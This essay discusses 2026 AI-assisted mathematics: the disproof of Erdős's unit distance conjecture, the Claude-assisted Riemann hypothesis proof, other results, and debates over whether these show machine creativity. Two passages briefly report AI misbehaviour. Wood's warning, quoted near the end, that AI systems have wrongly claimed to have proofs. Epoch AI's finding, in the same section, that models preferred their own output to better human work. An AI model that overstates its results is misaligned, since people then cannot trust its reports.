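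In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a distance longer than the gap between neighbouring points. From any point well inside the grid, 16 other points are exactly √65 away, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, we get about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 instead of 65 doubles this to 16n, and larger grids allow still better choices.

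The improvement grows slowly, though. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however large n becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had tested on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and the paper has no human co-authors. So Erdős posed the question and people at OpenAI chose to include it in the test, but the model came up with the proof strategy.

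*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof and comments by nine mathematicians. The proof starts from Erdős's grid. We can write the point a across and b up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The proof also uses number fields, which are larger systems of numbers. In the fields it uses, each number corresponds to f points in the plane, where f can be as large as we like.

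The proof takes the numbers whose f points all lie within a fixed distance of the centre, then keeps just one of the f points for each number. This gives an arrangement in the plane. Two of its points are one unit apart if the difference between their numbers has size 1, and the proof shows that a great many differences do. If the arrangement has at most B^f points and at least A^f pairs, the number of pairs is at least n to the power

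log A / log B

With the invented values A = 110 and B = 100, this exponent is about 1.02, and it does not shrink as f grows. The difficulty is finding an endless series of fields in which A stays above B. Number theorists had known how to build suitable series since the 1960s, but had not used them for this problem.

### Why people had missed it

Sawin explains why this approach looked unpromising. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its numbers, but this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, whichever field we choose. Someone who tried successively larger fields would have seen no improvement and had no reason to continue, and a search that rewarded progress at every step would have found none to reward. The gain appears only if the fields keep growing while the distances stay fixed.

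Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample himself. He thought of using larger and larger fields, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. So he had the idea, but ranked it too low among the options in his search to pursue it. Thomas Bloom adds that, to succeed, a mathematician would also have had to know the relevant number theory and spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed.

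Timothy Gowers, whose group at Cambridge works on automatic theorem proving, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For this problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof takes only one bit, but Gowers wants to count surprising hints for more. If experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for example, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits. Another hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try fields of increasing size while keeping certain prime factors small.

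This is close to Yudkowsky's search ordering, with the experts of the day as the audience. Gowers guesses that the hints for this disproof would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in print. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more hints.

The nine mathematicians differ in how original they find the result. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bloom describes the construction as a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid, and says some people may be disappointed that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but she says nobody had a particular reason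 to assemble one.

These judgements are compatible. The model applied known ideas from one part of mathematics to a problem in another, which Boden calls combining. It introduced no new basic concept, but mathematicians had missed this combination for decades.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Gowers at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof would have disturbed him because he expected it to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Six months later, an AI system helped to prove a much more famous conjecture.

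The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is too high by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a million when the limit is a trillion.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

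Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student, and supplied the first direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

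Their argument derives from one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero at every point in some set, and each zero repeats ten times, the set can have at most ten points rather than 100.

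The usual way to test whether a function has a repeated zero is to differentiate it. For example, x³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 0, where the function and its first two derivatives are all 0. Alpöge and Claude needed a similar test for whole numbers, which have no derivatives in the ordinary sense. They considered chains of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift would account for one repeat of the zero. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought the suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

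The credit is therefore hard to divide. Alpöge provided the direction, Claude provided at least one startling idea and most of the technical skill, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. By Alpöge's account, the proof did need surprising new ideas, so the limit that Gowers had described in May did not last long. But Alpöge contributed some of those ideas himself, so the proof is not a clear test of what AI can do alone.

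The proof did not require mathematicians to accept new basic concepts. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) presents a shorter arrangement of it in ordinary mathematical language, using only results already in the literature, and is still more than 500 pages long. A proof built from known results can still be highly original, just as a novelist can write an original book using only words from the dictionary. But mathematicians could judge this proof by the standards they already had, unlike the astronomers who had to choose between Ptolemy and Copernicus.

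Some people value the result less because they do not yet understand it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof should give people insight, which a vast computer file does not. The theorem is proved either way, but Deutsch defines creativity as creating explanations, so by his definition it matters whether the proof explains anything. Whether it does may become clearer as mathematicians work through written versions like Liu's.

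Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this could be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison works well for Claude's chain of lifts, which was valuable and very unexpected, but less well for the proof as a whole, since no Go player guided AlphaGo during the game.

In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky says that people could previously have asked whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answered that doubt, because people had named the problem in advance as a test. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

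Anthropic reports that, in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis as requested but found a different result and volunteered to write it up as a paper. It recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Claude must have judged that something other than its target was worth keeping, which is a modest example of the freedom that Deutsch thinks fixed goals rule out. But a system with the fixed goal of being useful to mathematicians might do the same.

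### Old questions and borrowed methods

Other results from the autumn of 2026 also answered questions that people had already asked. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians already knew that a proof would be valuable, because it would also settle several other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The models therefore had a well-defined goal, although reaching it may still have required new ideas.

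The elliptic curve records look more like ordinary optimisation. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and the higher its rank, the richer its supply of solutions in fractions. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so people supplied both the number to increase and the basic method. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves cannot by itself prove that they don't.

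Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and that OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The conjecture implies that the permanent of a table of numbers is much harder to calculate than the determinant, although their formulas look nearly the same. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

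Such a near tie makes it difficult to measure how creative either system was. Without Anthropic's system, the world would have had a proof a few hours later. But people had not found one in four decades, and by that comparison both systems achieved a great deal. Simon's word-frequency law raised the same problem, because other people had independently found very similar models.

### Is the third box still empty?

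Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three categories. The first is a new solution or capability, such as a prediction or a device. The second is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws, and the third is a new mathematical framework or organising principle, such as calculus or field theory. They found AI examples for the first two, including weather forecasting and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark for the third.

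Shalyt and colleagues wrote before the autumn's proofs, most of which belong in the first category. Alpöge and Claude proved what Riemann had already conjectured about the primes. The unit distance disproof is a new construction. The chain of theta lifts might become a framework if mathematicians find many other uses for it, but it is too soon to know. Shalyt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. For example, the equations for a black hole were technically one solution of Einstein's theory, but they changed how physicists understood it.

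Two proposals in fundamental physics from November 2026 come closer to the third box. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on combining gravity with quantum theory. The 83-page preprint deals with gravity in empty space, and Chandrasekaran says it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Nobody has verified the proposal, and physicists are disputing it. A proof-checker could confirm the mathematics, but not whether the theory describes nature.

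The other proposal concerns the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists have tried for decades to define it on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous space and time. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Even a complete answer would strengthen the foundations of an existing theory rather than replace it.

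The third box therefore still seems empty. This is only weak evidence of a permanent limit, because AI systems have been able to do research at this level for only a short time, and people often recognise a framework years after somebody proposes it.

Shalyt and colleagues think AI systems are bad at judging which new ideas are worth developing. They do not think the systems lack creativity, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". The best physicists have a feel for which ideas to develop, but they rarely write down how they choose, so AI systems have little to learn this from. Simon's theory of discovery left much the same ability unexplained.

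Mathematics has frameworks too, and the mathematician David Bessis thinks people undervalue them (*The fall of the theorem economy*, 2026). He writes that one of his theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which he could state it easily. One of his definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem in his field, and he got far more credit for the solution than for the definition. If this is typical, a list of solved problems leaves out much of the creative work that made the solutions possible.

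### When nobody can check the answer

AI systems look much less impressive when given the work of a research group. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

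These results probably differ from the proofs more because the models stopped at their first attempts and judged their own work badly than because they reused ideas. Reuse alone does not explain the difference, since the unit distance disproof also relied heavily on published ideas. Its achievement was to choose the right ones and make them work together. In mathematics, a proof-checker can reject a faulty attempt and the system can then try again, but no such program can detect that a research question is dull or that a model has overlooked the main finding.

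Selection also makes the proofs look more representative than they are. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best mathematics by AI systems working alone has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A model that can solve 2% of the problems on a list of 500 will solve about ten, and all ten may make the news. But someone who gives it a single problem will usually see it fail. Wood also warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof.

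### Who set the problem?

These discoveries can be read as evidence that stronger optimisation keeps achieving what people used to call creativity. Many people once thought that good Go required an intuition that computers would lack for a long time, but AlphaGo won by learning and search. Gowers thought a proof with a major new idea would be a much more worrying sign than a counterexample, and such a proof arrived within six months. If this continues, the remaining examples of special human creativity may just be problems that AI systems have not solved yet.

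The other reading is that people still supplied the goals and the frameworks. Erdős, Riemann and Valiant posed the questions, and generations of mathematicians built the theories that the proofs use and decided which questions mattered. OpenAI itself writes that "people choose the problems that matter". In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) draws a related distinction between two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly by solving a list of major problems. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended, and its development depends partly on human purposes and experience.

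We cannot decide between these readings by counting the problems AI systems have solved, because people had already stated each problem and agreed on what would count as a solution. If two AI systems were equally good at proving theorems, but only one could also invent important new questions, they would solve the same number of problems from any set of famous ones. Both systems would be equally likely to get that score, so by Bayes' theorem it should not change our opinion about which one we have.

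The fact that people chose the problems is also weak evidence that AI systems lack creativity. AI companies have good reasons to use famous questions, since people already agree that they are hard and worth answering. Neither Alpöge nor Claude posed the Riemann hypothesis. If working on someone else's question ruled out creativity, most mathematicians who have proved a famous conjecture would not count as creative.

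The division between setting a problem and solving it is not sharp either. OpenAI's model was free to look for a proof or a counterexample, and it put most of its effort into the one experts thought unlikely to succeed. It therefore pursued a different aim within the problem from most of the people who had worked on it, although the larger aim was still to find out whether Erdős was right.

A better test would let AI systems choose their own questions and record all of them, including the ones they abandoned. Years later, specialists could compare how much mathematics those questions had led to with how much had come from questions people posed at the same time. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be very good at asking interesting questions, formulating definitions and building theories. If he is right, people will no longer be the only source of goals and frameworks. But to show that producing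 these was also optimisation, someone would still have to specify what the systems were optimising for precisely enough to predict which questions they would choose.
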